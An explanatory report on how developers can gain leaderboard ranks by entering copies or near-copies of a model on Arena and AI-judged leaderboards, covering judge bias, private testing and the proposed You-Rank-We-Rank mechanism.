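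| The rule names one winner | The site ranks every entry, on many boards | Copies can take several top places |
| The rule may draw the winner by lot | The site publishes an order | A proven chance of winning doesn't translate into a rank |
| Every entry is visible | Developers can withdraw private variants | The rule never sees the discarded variants |
| The contest has a fixed list of entries | Entries join and leave while voting continues | A developer can keep adding copies until one does well |

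The first two rows matter most. Suppose the scores of 22 November 2026 were exactly right, and Gemini 4 Carbon was 15 points better than the third-placed entry. With 101 votes between them, about the average for a pair on the board, Carbon would win the majority only 67% of the time. Two exact copies of Carbon, each with 101 votes against that rival, would get the same result 56% of the time, only slightly more often than the 50% expected from two coin flips. Carbon would need about 2,900 votes against that rival to raise its chance of winning the majority to 99%.

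With 101 votes on each pair, Carbon would win a majority against all nine other entries in the top ten less than 5% of the time. Randomized Death Match is certain to choose an undefeated entry if there is one, but the votes would rarely produce one here, even though the best model truly beats all the others.

Sampled results also turn exact copies into near-copies. Delemazure shows that a slight departure from exact cloning is enough to break the strict clone test, which requires that the other clone win when a winning clone is removed. Suppose ten voters rank three candidates A-B-C, ten rank them C-B-A and one ranks them A-C-B. B and C are exact clones, and A and B are nearly so, since only one of the 21 voters ranks C between them.

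If the rule treats both pairs as clones, nobody can win:

- If A wins, removing A should make B win, but C beats B by 11 votes to 10.
- If B wins, removing B should make C win, but A beats C by 11 to 10.
- If C wins, removing C should make B win, but A beats B by 11 to 10.

Every rule that follows the majority between two candidates therefore fails the strict test for near-clones, no matter how small the share of voters who separate the near-clones.

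### Equal entries have equal chances

Suppose n developers have equally good models. One enters k copies of its model and the others enter one model each, which makes k + n − 1 entries. Every pair of entries gets the same number of votes, and each vote is an independent coin flip. The rule picks exactly one winner from the votes and is ownership-blind, meaning its choice doesn't depend on who owns which entry.

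The developer's chance of winning follows in four steps:

1. Swap the names of any two entries. Every possible set of votes is as likely as it was before, because all the votes are coin flips.
2. An ownership-blind rule responds to the swap only by swapping the two entries' chances of winning.
3. The two entries must therefore have had the same chance on average. This holds for any two entries, so all of them have the same chance.
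4. The chances add up to 1, so each is 1 / (k + n − 1).

The developer owns k entries, so its chance is

k / (k + n − 1)

Hays and colleagues give this formula for Arena's current ranking, as an example of how much a developer can gain by entering copies. But the derivation doesn't depend on how the rule turns votes into a winner. The formula therefore applies to every rule that ignores who owns each entry, including ranked pairs, Schulze's method, maximal lotteries and Randomized Death Match, if the site applies the rule to sampled votes. If a rule allows ties, the formula also requires a fair draw between the tied entries.

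A small case confirms this for Randomized Death Match. Two copies of a model compete with one equally good rival, and the majority of an odd number of votes decides each match. The three matches have eight equally likely combinations of results. In six of them, one entry beats both others and wins, and each entry is equally likely to do so. In the other two, the results form a cycle, and each entry wins a third of the time. The copies therefore win 2/3 of the time, which matches the formula.

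The next table compares two three-developer contests under Randomized Death Match. In the middle column, the results are fixed in a cycle and every copy repeats its original's results. In the last column, the models are equal and every copy has its own votes.

| Copies | Fixed cycle | Equal models, sampled votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% |
| 10 | 15% | 83% |
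| 100 | 2% | 98% |

Dinev and Weinberg prove that the chance in the middle column tends to zero. In the last column, it tends to 1.

Extra copies help the developer only when each copy gets a separate random draw, so randomness alone doesn't explain the difference. Suppose instead that a single coin flip decides each match between two developers, and all copies of a model share the result. The copied model beats both rivals a quarter of the time, and the three form a cycle another quarter of the time. If P(k) is the chance in the middle column, the developer wins with probability 1/4 + P(k)/4, which falls from 33% with one entry to 29% with ten.

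The symmetry would also fail if the rule used information other than votes to distinguish the copies, such as the similarity measure that Procaccia and colleagues use.

### When the rival is better

Copies can also beat a better rival under Randomized Death Match. Suppose k copies face one rival, and each copy has a chance p of winning the majority against it. When j copies remain, there are j(j + 1)/2 possible matches, and j of them involve the rival. The rival therefore leaves in that round with probability 2p/(j + 1). Otherwise a copy leaves. The rival wins only if it survives every round, so

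P(rival wins) = (1 − 2p/2) × (1 − 2p/3) × … × (1 − 2p/(k + 1))

With p = 1/2, this product is 1/(k + 1), which agrees with the symmetry argument. With p = 0, the rival always wins, as in the theorems. But for any p above zero, the product shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the chance that one of the copies wins tends to 1. The same happens with any fixed number of rivals, provided each copy has some minimum chance above zero of beating each of them.

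The next table gives the copies' chance against a rival that is 15 points better.

| Copies | 101 votes per pair | 2,900 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1% |
| 2 | 48% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 67% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.0% |

With 101 votes per pair, three copies of the worse model win more often than not. With 2,900 votes per pair, the developer would need about a quadrillion copies for an even chance. With that many votes, the fixed-result theorem describes the contest well enough for practical purposes, although the limit it gives is still wrong.

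Arena's current Bradley–Terry fit handles a 15-point gap better because it uses each entry's votes against every opponent. At 102 votes per pair on a 427-model board, each entry has about 43,000 votes and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so five copies have practically no chance of making up the gap. Randomized Death Match keeps only the winner of each pair and discards the margin, so replacing Arena's fit with it could make luck more important.

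### More votes separate unequal models only

The formula k / (k + n − 1) doesn't depend on the number of votes. If two models are equal, more votes shrink the gap between their scores, but chance still determines which one is ahead. A lucky lead of four points may shrink to one, and the site still has to rank one of them first.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, prove a matching result for benchmarks, where the sample consists of tasks rather than votes. They divide models into tiers of exactly equal quality. As the number of tasks N grows, the order of the tiers becomes certain, but the order within a tier stays random, so which top-tier model ranks first is still a matter of chance. The top score is too high on average, but this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

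Xu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equality between rival models is an idealisation, but small gaps have almost the same effect in a limited sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 models they studied shared the lead at 79.2%. When they repeatedly resampled the tasks, each of those two came first about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked model came first 26% of the time. They estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score. The median record-setting improvement on this benchmark in 2025 was 0.8 points.

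On Arena's November board, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both scored 1,512. If the two models are equally strong and each entry gets the same number of votes, entering a second copy of either would raise its developer's chance of finishing ahead of the other from 1/2 to 2/3.

When the models differ in quality, more votes do protect the better one. In the earlier example, where the rival is 5 points better on fitted scores, the weaker developer needs about 4 copies for an even chance of finishing ahead if each entry gets 4,800 votes. It needs about 28 copies at 19,000 votes per entry, and more than 10,000 copies at 77,000.

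### Does it matter who wins a tie?

One could object that the symmetry argument describes a harmless case, because if all the models are equally good, the winner is as good a choice as any other.

That is true for the user, but developers compete for the credit. Suppose ten developers have equal models, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%, and each rival's falls to 5.3%. Every entry is equally likely to take any place, so the copies fill an average of 5.3 of the top ten places, leaving 4.7 for the nine rivals. The ranking would mislead customers or investors who use it to judge developers.

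The formula applies separately to each board. A developer with one open-weight model and three equal open-weight rivals has a 25% chance of leading the open-weight board. Adding a second copy raises that chance to 40%, whatever happens on the overall board.

Rivals can enter copies too. If all ten developers enter ten copies each, each developer's chance returns to 10%, but the site now has 100 entries. With the same total number of votes, each entry gets a tenth as many, and its standard error is 3.2 times as large. This also hurts users, because the site becomes worse at detecting which models are better. No single developer has a reason to stop, since withdrawing its nine extra copies would lower its chance to 1/91.

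### Why the collusion results don't settle it

Ding and Weinberg's result comes closest to covering an arena, because it limits the gain from collusion when match results are random. If every match is a coin flip, that limit is zero.

Yet a developer gains a lot from copies in that case. Against one equal rival, entering a second copy raises the developer's chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, though fixing the match between the two copies adds nothing more. The collusion result doesn't cover the gain from adding a team, because it compares two tournaments with the same teams.

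One of their lemmas does help on an arena. If two entries are equally likely to beat any given outsider, they gain nothing by fixing the result of their own match in advance, under any ownership-blind rule. Reversing that result has the same effect as swapping the two entries' names, which leaves their combined chance of winning unchanged.

Dinev and Weinberg's argument that copies can't profit from fixing matches among themselves under Randomized Death Match also holds when results are random, provided the developer has to fix the matches before it knows how each copy has done against outsiders. If it already knew, it could protect whichever copy had been luckiest.

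### Near-copies and shared luck

Near-copies would help a developer less if their errors were correlated. Suppose two variants and one rival are equally good, with normally distributed errors, and the rival's error is independent of the variants'. If the variants' errors are also independent of each other, their developer has a 67% chance of finishing first. If the variants' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to about 62%, and at 0.9 it falls to 55%. If their errors are identical, the second variant adds nothing and the chance is 50%.

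On an arena, separate voters and prompts keep the correlation between similar models' random errors low. The correlation is higher on a fixed test, but it can still be lower than one would expect. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and scored them on two benchmarks. The variants' results had a typical correlation of about 0.9 across individual questions, but only 0.46 for the combined score, which would decide a ranking. The smaller benchmark, with 9% of the questions, caused 91% of the random variation in that score.

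The second figure also depends on what counts as chance. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger benchmark instead of single questions. A platform can't assume that chance affects variants' scores in the same way just because the variants give similar answers.

### Hidden entries and late entries

A developer can get the same advantage without listing the copies on the public board. Suppose it tests k equal copies privately, then publishes the one with the highest score and keeps that copy's votes from the test. If each copy has as many votes as each rival, the published entry leads when the best of the k scores beats all n − 1 rival scores, which again has probability k / (k + n − 1). A clone-independent rule can't correct for the private copies because the public board shows only n entries. Singh and colleagues described this kind of selection on Arena.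 If the site scores every entry on fresh votes alone, the chance returns to 1/n.

If entry is continuous, a developer can also keep adding copies until one leads. Against nine rivals as good as its model, the chance that none of its k copies leads is 9/(k + 9). The developer therefore has an even chance of succeeding by the ninth copy, assuming that each copy gets as many votes as each rival and that existing scores don't change.

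Real latecomers could do better still, because they start with fewer votes than their rivals. In the extreme case, the rivals' scores have settled at their common true value. Each new copy is then as likely to start above all of them as below, and at least one of three copies starts above them 87.5% of the time. Later votes would pull that copy's score back down, but it may already have spent time in first place.

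Arena also affects each copy's chance of ranking first, because it chooses which models meet. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that Arena changed its sampling weights as models joined and left. With unequal sampling, identical copies no longer have exactly equal chances, but a developer who enters more of them still gets extra chances at a lucky score.

### What carries over to an arena

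The voting results still help when voters' tastes differ. In the earlier example, A beat both rivals head to head, but a Bradley–Terry fit ranked it behind B until A's developer added two copies. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner ranks A first with or without the copies, once there are enough votes to identify the majority in each pair. A's narrowest win was 55% against C, and with about 540 votes on that pair, A would get the majority 99% of the time.

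If no copy is evenly matched with an outsider, and no two outsiders are evenly matched, the probability that the observed majorities match the true ones tends to 1 as votes accumulate. A rule based on those majorities then behaves as its theorem describes. Matches between exact copies stay random, but under Randomized Death Match their results don't affect the copies' combined chance of winning. Rules that use margins also need enough votes to put the margins in the right order.

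To protect against extra draws, a platform has to break one of the conditions in the symmetry argument:

- It can use ownership information, so that the rule no longer treats a developer's tenth entry like a rival's first.
- It can make developers commit in advance to the entry they consider best, so that they can't claim whichever one turns out lucky.
- It can score a privately tested variant on fresh votes alone, though this doesn't help when all the copies stay public.
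- It can publish a coarser ranking, in which entries that the votes can't separate share first place. An equal rival then keeps its place however many copies join it.

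## Does an AI judge remove the advantage of entering many variants?

An AI judge can remove most of the advantage of entering exact copies, but not of entering near-copies. Exact copies gain on an arena because human votes are scarce, which leaves sampling noise in the scores. A language model can compare answers so cheaply that a leaderboard can make this noise very small. But the judge also has biases, and a developer that tests many near-copies will tend to pick one that the judge overrates. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't reduce that bias.

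### How AI-judged leaderboards work

An AI-judged leaderboard gives every model the same list of prompts and uses another language model to compare the answers. In the simplest design, the judge compares each entry's answers with those of one fixed reference model, and the entry's score is its win rate.

Arena-Hard-Auto works this way, using 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the judge is GPT-4 and the reference is GPT-4-0314, an early release of the same model. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and reference. Researchers were still using its results in 2026.

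Other leaderboards turn comparisons between models into Elo scores. EQ-Bench does this for emotional intelligence in role-play, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. On GDPval-AA v2.1, a panel of AI judges compares the files that models produce for 220 workplace tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The same company's AA-Briefcase combines pairwise comparisons with pass-or-fail checks. Arena still ranks chat models by human votes, but in October 2026 it began using an AI judge to detect failed commands for one score on its leaderboard for agents.

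### What more verdicts cannot fix

A variant's measured score has four parts:

measured score = quality + judge bias + prompt luck + random noise

Quality here means how often human voters would prefer the variant to the reference, over all prompts of the relevant kind. Judge bias is how much more often the AI judge prefers the variant than those voters would. Prompt luck is how much better the variant does on the chosen prompts than on others like them. Random noise is how much the result would vary if the models answered the same prompts again and the judge compared the new answers.

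Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, worked out how extra data affects each source of error. With n prompts, m answers to each prompt and K judges for each answer, the variance of a score is

P/n + A/(n × m) + R/(n × m × K) + J(K)

P is the variation between prompts, A is the variation between repeated answers, and R is the remaining variation in single verdicts. J(K) is the variation that comes from which judges the platform uses. Collecting more answers to the same prompts shrinks only the A and R terms. J(K) falls only when the platform uses more judges, and it reaches zero when the platform uses the whole panel. Any bias that all the judges share remains even then.

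In a test on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, five models answered the questions and also judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. With one answer per question and one judge, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score. Part of that variance arises because some judges are stricter, which lowers every model's score and doesn't change the ranking. But the small Qwen model tied for first place when it was the judge, while the other four judges all ranked it last.

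### An example with 27 variants

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants on 500 prompts against one reference. Across the variants, the standard deviations are 1 percentage point for quality, 2 for judge bias, 1 for prompt luck and 2 for random noise. Prompt luck and random noise combine to √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 points, the most that 500 independent win-or-lose verdicts can produce. The other figures are illustrative.

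If the four parts are independent and normally distributed, the best of 27 scores averages 2.00 combined standard deviations above the mean, as in private testing on Arena. Each part contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance. The table gives the results in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding.

| Test | Total gain | Quality | Judge bias | Prompt luck | Random noise |
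|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one run | 6.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Same 500 prompts, unlimited runs | 4.9 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unlimited prompts | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the noise reduces the total gain but increases the part that comes from judge bias, because random variation no longer obscures which variant the judge overrates most.

Retesting the winner with the same judge doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the developer picks its winner after unlimited runs on the 500 prompts, and the platform then tests that winner on new prompts. On average, the winner keeps 4.1 of the 4.9 points, so the result looks sound. With human voters, it would keep only 0.8. Fresh votes correct a lucky score on Arena, but here the platform would need a different judge as well as new prompts.

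Exact copies have the same quality, judge bias and prompt luck, so their scores differ only by random noise. With 27 copies in place of the 27 variants, the best score is 4.0 points too high after one run, but only 0.4 after the platform averages 100 runs. For the near-copies, the gain after 100 runs is still 4.9 points.

Doing 100 runs is impractical for some AI-judged leaderboards. GDPval-AA runs each of its 220 tasks once, and each run requires a model to work through a task and produce files. A second copy of the model would produce different files and could score higher by luck. Having the judges compare the same files again wouldn't remove that luck.

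Prompt luck can also affect ranks. Yang and Chen examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions and no AI judge. They compared 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other and made by different developers. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before accounting for private testing.

Chance can also affect near-copies' scores quite separately on the same questions, as it did for Yang and Chen's small Qwen variants. For all their groups of variants made by ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the typical correlation between scores was 0.42 to 0.58. The correlation was 0.81 for variants trained on preferences between answers, which changed the model less.

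### How much judge bias varies between variants

The size of the gain depends on how much judge bias differs among one developer's variants. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, come closest to measuring this difference. They trained several versions of the same base model on answers to the same 30,000 prompts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote the answers for one version, then judged the versions against each other.

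AI judges often preferred models trained on their own answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini judged two versions of Qwen-2.5-14B, each trained on a different judge's answers, the bias score on Arena-Hard was 37.1%. If the two versions were otherwise equal and there were no ties, each judge would have picked the version trained on its own answers about 69% of the time. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the judges, the score was only 1.0%. A judge's bias toward one variant of a base model over another can therefore be large or almost absent.

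A developer can benefit from a judge's preference for certain training data without knowing which data it prefers. If the developer trains its variants on different mixtures of AI-written answers, it can test them all and keep the one that scores highest.

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own answers, and any answers from its family came from a model of a different size. To avoid mistaking quality for bias, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On average, support for those answers was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than that, and the median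 gap was 1.1 points.

This bias doesn't help a developer choose between variants if the judge favours them all equally, but it raises all their scores relative to rivals from other families. Its size varies. The lift was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges.

Judges probably favour models from their own family partly because they prefer text they find easy to predict. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for predictability, the family effect they measured fell by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove a cause. Hiding the models' names is unlikely to help much if the bias comes from the text. In a medical test in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges overrated their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias.

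### The ArenaHard experiment

Singh and colleagues showed how much training can change a score given by an AI judge. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. GPT-4o then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

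| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising by 26 points. That is too large to be luck, because a 95% confidence interval for a win rate from 500 prompts is at most about ±4.4 points.

Arena rightly objected that the experiment was not evidence of a gain on Arena itself, because it used a static benchmark with an AI judge and no human labels. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across many models doesn't show that human voters would reward the same changes to one model as the AI judge does.

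The experiment also doesn't show how much of the rise came from better quality. The trained versions may have become better at answering Arena's prompts, or they may have picked up a style that GPT-4o scores higher. Human votes on the three versions would help separate these explanations. Either way, a developer choosing among the three by Arena-Hard score would have picked the last one.

### The choice of opponent

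A variant can also score well because it does especially well against the reference model, since an AI judge's comparisons don't always fit a single order of quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts where a judge's verdicts on three models were inconsistent, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4% of AlpacaEval prompts when the models were far apart in quality and on 8% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%.

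The inconsistencies mostly averaged out over the whole prompt set, and no three models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. But the sizes of the wins didn't fit one scale. When the researchers used each of 20 models in turn as the reference, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. So a developer that tests many variants against one reference would also be selecting for variants that do well against that particular model.

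Xu, Ruis and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other, instead of with a single fixed reference, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model. In their test, this raised one measure of agreement with Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%, after a correction for answer length. Dropping the fixed reference also reduces one way of gaming the ranking, but it lets copies affect their rivals' scores, as on Arena. With a fixed reference, a new copy is never compared with a rival, so it doesn't change the rival's score.

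### How few verdicts decide first place

Using an AI judge does not by itself make a close ranking secure. Huang, Shen and colleagues (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025) looked for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each verdict affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to check the result.

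| Data | Judge | Verdicts removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The leader was more stable under AI verdicts on Chatbot Arena and under human verdicts on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither kind of verdict is consistently more fragile. They suggest MT-Bench is more stable because it uses carefully designed questions and expert human judges.

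In the two human votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena, one GPT-4 version unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it ahead of another GPT-4 version, so OpenAI would have held first place either way.

These figures describe the worst case, because the researchers chose which verdicts to remove. They show how close the leaders were, but they don't measure how often chance would reorder them. With ten times as many verdicts and the same win rates, the order would be more statistically certain, but removing roughly the same share of verdicts would still reverse it.

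### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have entered several variants of one model on an AI-judged leaderboard and measured how much the developer gained. Yang and Chen studied selecting among variants, but on tests with fixed correct answers. Research on AI judges has mostly examined selecting individual answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for example, judges chose among 16 answers to each programming problem, and the judges' scores differed from the results of running the code.

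The 27-variant example therefore shows how the gain would arise, but not how large it is in practice. Researchers could measure the gain without a developer's private data. They would train variants of an open-weight model, use one judge to select the best, and collect human votes on both the winner and the discarded variants.

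## Can developers' own rankings remove the reward for copies?

Developers' own rankings can remove most of the reward for copies, provided that developers rank their entries before anyone votes. Copies help a developer on an arena because it can claim whichever one gets a lucky score. You-Rank-We-Rank (YRWR), a mechanism that Hays and colleagues propose, requires each developer to name its best entry in advance, and none of its other entries can then score higher. This works well when the list of entries is fixed, but much less well when developers can keep adding entries, as they can on Arena.

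### How the mechanism works

YRWR adds two steps to Arena's procedure, the first and the third below:

1. Each developer ranks all its entries from best to worst.
2. People vote as usual, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
3. The site replaces each entry's score with the lowest score among that entry and all those its developer ranked above it.
4. The site sorts all the entries by their corrected scores. If two entries from one developer tie, the developer's own order decides. The site can break ties between developers however it likes.

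Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, and the votes give one of them 1,500 points and the other 1,506.

| Developer's first choice | Its corrected score | Corrected score of the other copy | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy with 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The copy with 1,506 | 1,506 | 1,500 | 1,506 |

The developer's best corrected score always equals the raw score of its first choice. The first choice keeps its raw score because the developer ranks no entry above it, and no other entry's corrected score can exceed that score. Under Arena's current rule, the developer's best score would be 1,506 in both cases.

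Because the two copies are identical, the developer can't know which will score higher. It gets the higher score half the time and the lower score otherwise, which is no better than entering one copy. This holds even if the site doesn't know that the entries are copies.

The cap also covers near-copies and unrelated models from the same developer. If the six closely matched Anthropic entries described earlier are equally good, the company's best score is about 3 points too high on average. YRWR would remove that excess, because the best score would come from the entry Anthropic had ranked first.

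The earlier result, that a developer entering k copies against n − 1 equal rivals wins with probability k / (k + n − 1), doesn't apply to YRWR because it covers only rules that ignore who owns each entry. Under YRWR, the developer leads only if its first choice outscores all n − 1 rivals. Those n entries are equally good and have equal numbers of votes, so the developer's chance of leading is 1/n. If one of ten equal developers enters ten copies, its chance of first place is 10% instead of 53%.

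### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 compares entering exactly one copy of each distinct model with every other plan, such as entering several copies or leaving a model out. For any ε above zero, if the number of votes per pair, s, and the number of entries, m, are both large enough, no other plan can raise the developer's expected payoff by more than ε. The payoff is the combined weight of the boards the developer tops.

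The result holds whatever rivals enter and whatever rankings developers submit. Even a completely wrong ranking removes the reward for copies, as long as the developer can't change it after seeing the votes.

The guarantee is approximate because YRWR doesn't correct the new-competitor effect, which can still shift the raw scores of rivals and of the developer's first choice.

The paper's introduction gives the largest possible gain as order 1/√s, so four times as many votes would halve it. But the limit in the lemma behind the theorem also depends on the number of entries. The theorem gives no values for its thresholds, so nobody can use it to check whether Arena's 102 votes per pair are enough.

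The proof also needs a limit on the number of copies, which the theorem doesn't state. In the paper's model, every copy brings its own votes, so adding 427 copies to a 427-entry board would double the votes for every entry. Suppose the copied model is truly 5 points better than its only serious rival, and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points before the copies are added. The extra votes would raise the better model's chance of finishing ahead from 92% to 98%. This loophole is harmless in practice, since it only helps the better model and would require about 28 million more votes.

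### What copies can still gain

The theorem counts only first places, but copies can also take lower places from rivals. Suppose a developer enters ten copies against an equally good rival, and all the scores have independent errors. Under YRWR, the copy in position j on the developer's list finishes ahead of the rival only if it and every copy above it outscore the rival. The chance of that is 1/(j + 1). Adding these chances for all ten copies gives

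1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 = 2.02

An average of two copies finish ahead of the rival, compared with five under the current rule and an average of 0.5 if the developer enters only one. Hays and colleagues leave payoffs for lower places to future work.

YRWR also doesn't remove the benefit of copies when that benefit doesn't come from luck. In the earlier example with voters of different tastes, two extra copies of model A lifted it above B. Under YRWR, the developer's first-ranked copy of A keeps its raw score, so A still ranks above B.

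Such shifts can be large in real voting data. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used over 100,000 Arena votes in *Leaderboard Hacking* and found that adding ten copies of a different, well-chosen model usually raised a target model by one to seven places, and by 15 at most. Each copy reused the original's recorded results, including any chance errors, so fresh votes might produce smaller shifts. It isn't clear that having developers rank their own models would prevent these shifts.

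### Accuracy depends on the developer's ranking

Proposition 4.2 shows that if every developer ranks its models correctly, the largest error on the board is never greater under YRWR than under the current rule. The proof has two steps. First, applying the cap to the true qualities wouldn't change them, because they already follow the developers' order. Second, if every raw score is within x points of the truth, the lowest of several scores is also within x points of the lowest of their true values.

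Some scores become less accurate, however. Taking the minimum pushes scores down, and the effect grows further down a developer's list. If a developer has ten equally good entries, the last one gets the lowest of ten scores, which is 1.54 standard errors too low on average. The typical error of that entry's final score is about 1.6 times that of its raw score.

YRWR puts all models in the right order if developers rank their own models correctly, votes are unlimited, and no two models are equally good, but a wrong ranking can keep the order wrong permanently. On the November board, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,507 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502. If Anthropic had ranked Fable 5.2 above Opus 5.5, YRWR would have lowered Opus 5.5 to 1,502. More votes could confirm that Opus 5.5 was better without ever raising it above Fable 5.2.

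### Why a developer might misrank its models on purpose

A developer that competes on several boards can have a reason to rank its models falsely. Hays and colleagues give the example of a developer with a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can lead the overall board, but the open one could lead the open-weight board. If the developer ranks them truthfully, an unlucky score for the closed model also lowers the open model's score. The developer can avoid this risk by ranking the open model first.

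A developer is more tempted to rank its open model ahead of a better closed model when the two are close in quality. Suppose the open model has one equally good open-weight rival, and every score has an independent standard error of 2.5 points. If the developer ranks its open model first, it leads the open-weight board half the time. If it ranks the closed model first, its chance of leading that board is 49% when the closed model is 5 points better, 44% when it is 2.5 points better, and 33% when the two are almost level.

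Proposition 4.5 shows that the gain from misranking shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. But copies also become less useful as votes accumulate, so this guarantee is strongest when YRWR is least needed. A developer may also have no reason to correct a false ranking. In this example, the closed model has no chance of leading any leaderboard, so its developer loses nothing by leaving it capped below its true score.

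### Two variants of the mechanism

Hays and colleagues propose one variant for rankings that are wrong and another for developers with a reason to misrank.

| Variant | Change to the cap | What the paper proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware (UA-YRWR) | An entry caps a lower-ranked one only if their confidence intervals overlap | With enough votes, the order becomes correct whatever the developers submit, if all qualities differ | The limit on the gain from copies rises from ε to ε + α |
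| Within-board (LOCAL-YRWR) | An entry caps only lower-ranked entries on the same board | At any number of votes, a developer with one copy of each model does best by ranking truthfully | Two models can appear in a different order on different boards |

In the uncertainty-aware variant, α is the accepted chance that at least one interval on the board does not contain the true score. If that chance is kept at 5% across 427 entries, the paper's correction for the number of pairs makes each interval about 2.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

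Such wide intervals would rarely separate leading models. Two entries 7 points apart, like Google's top two in November, would each need about 246,000 votes before their intervals stopped overlapping, and no entry on Arena's mid-November board had more than 195,000. Ordinary 95% intervals would separate the same two entries at about 38,000 votes each. They would wrongly separate two exact copies only about 0.6% of the time. A platform might reasonably accept that risk, but it would lose the paper's guarantee for the whole board.

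The within-board variant removes a developer's reason to misrank its models because a closed model no longer affects the open-weight board. On each board, the developer's best score is the raw score of the entry it ranks highest there, so it should put its strongest model first. The site has to define every board explicitly and calculate a separate ranking for each. The variant can't protect a reader who uses the overall list to pick the best model under a certain price.

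The results can also look inconsistent, because two models can swap places between the overall board and the open-weight board. Suppose a developer's closed model scores 1,480, its open model scores 1,486, and a rival's open model scores 1,483. If the developer ranks its closed model above its open one, the cap lowers the open model to 1,480 on the overall board, below the rival. The open-weight board excludes the closed model, so the developer's open model keeps its 1,486 there and ranks above the rival.

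### What the simulations found

Hays and colleagues tested YRWR and the current rule on the same simulated Arena boards, with each developer ranking its own models correctly. Under YRWR, extra copies gained almost nothing on average, even on boards with fewer than 30 votes per pair. Some models, mostly in the crowded middle of the board, still gained up to about two places from one extra copy, compared with about eight under the current rule.

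The simulations also counted the swaps of neighbouring entries needed to turn each ranking into the true one. YRWR's rankings needed fewer swaps than the current rule's on all six boards and with every number of copies tested, often dozens fewer. The difference grew as developers added copies.

The researchers then made the developers' rankings less reliable by adding random errors to the model qualities behind them. On a board of about 300 models, the order implied by the altered qualities was 30 to 400 swaps from the true one, depending on the size of the errors. YRWR stayed more accurate than the current rule at most noise levels, falling behind only when the number of swaps was about as large as the number of models.

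Small errors may be enough to reach that point. If a board has roughly one entry per point, 300 swaps among 300 models correspond to a typical error of only about 2 points in estimating each model's quality. A developer would need about 30,000 private votes on each variant to estimate its score that precisely. YRWR can therefore tolerate mistakes between nearly equal models, but these simulations don't show that it would tolerate much larger ones.

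### When the developer doesn't know which variant is best

Hays and colleagues suggest private testing for a developer that can't rank its own variants. The developer tests the variants under codenames, uses the results to decide its ranking, and then enters them publicly. The public score must use only new votes. Otherwise, the developer could rank the luckiest variant first and keep the votes that made it look best.

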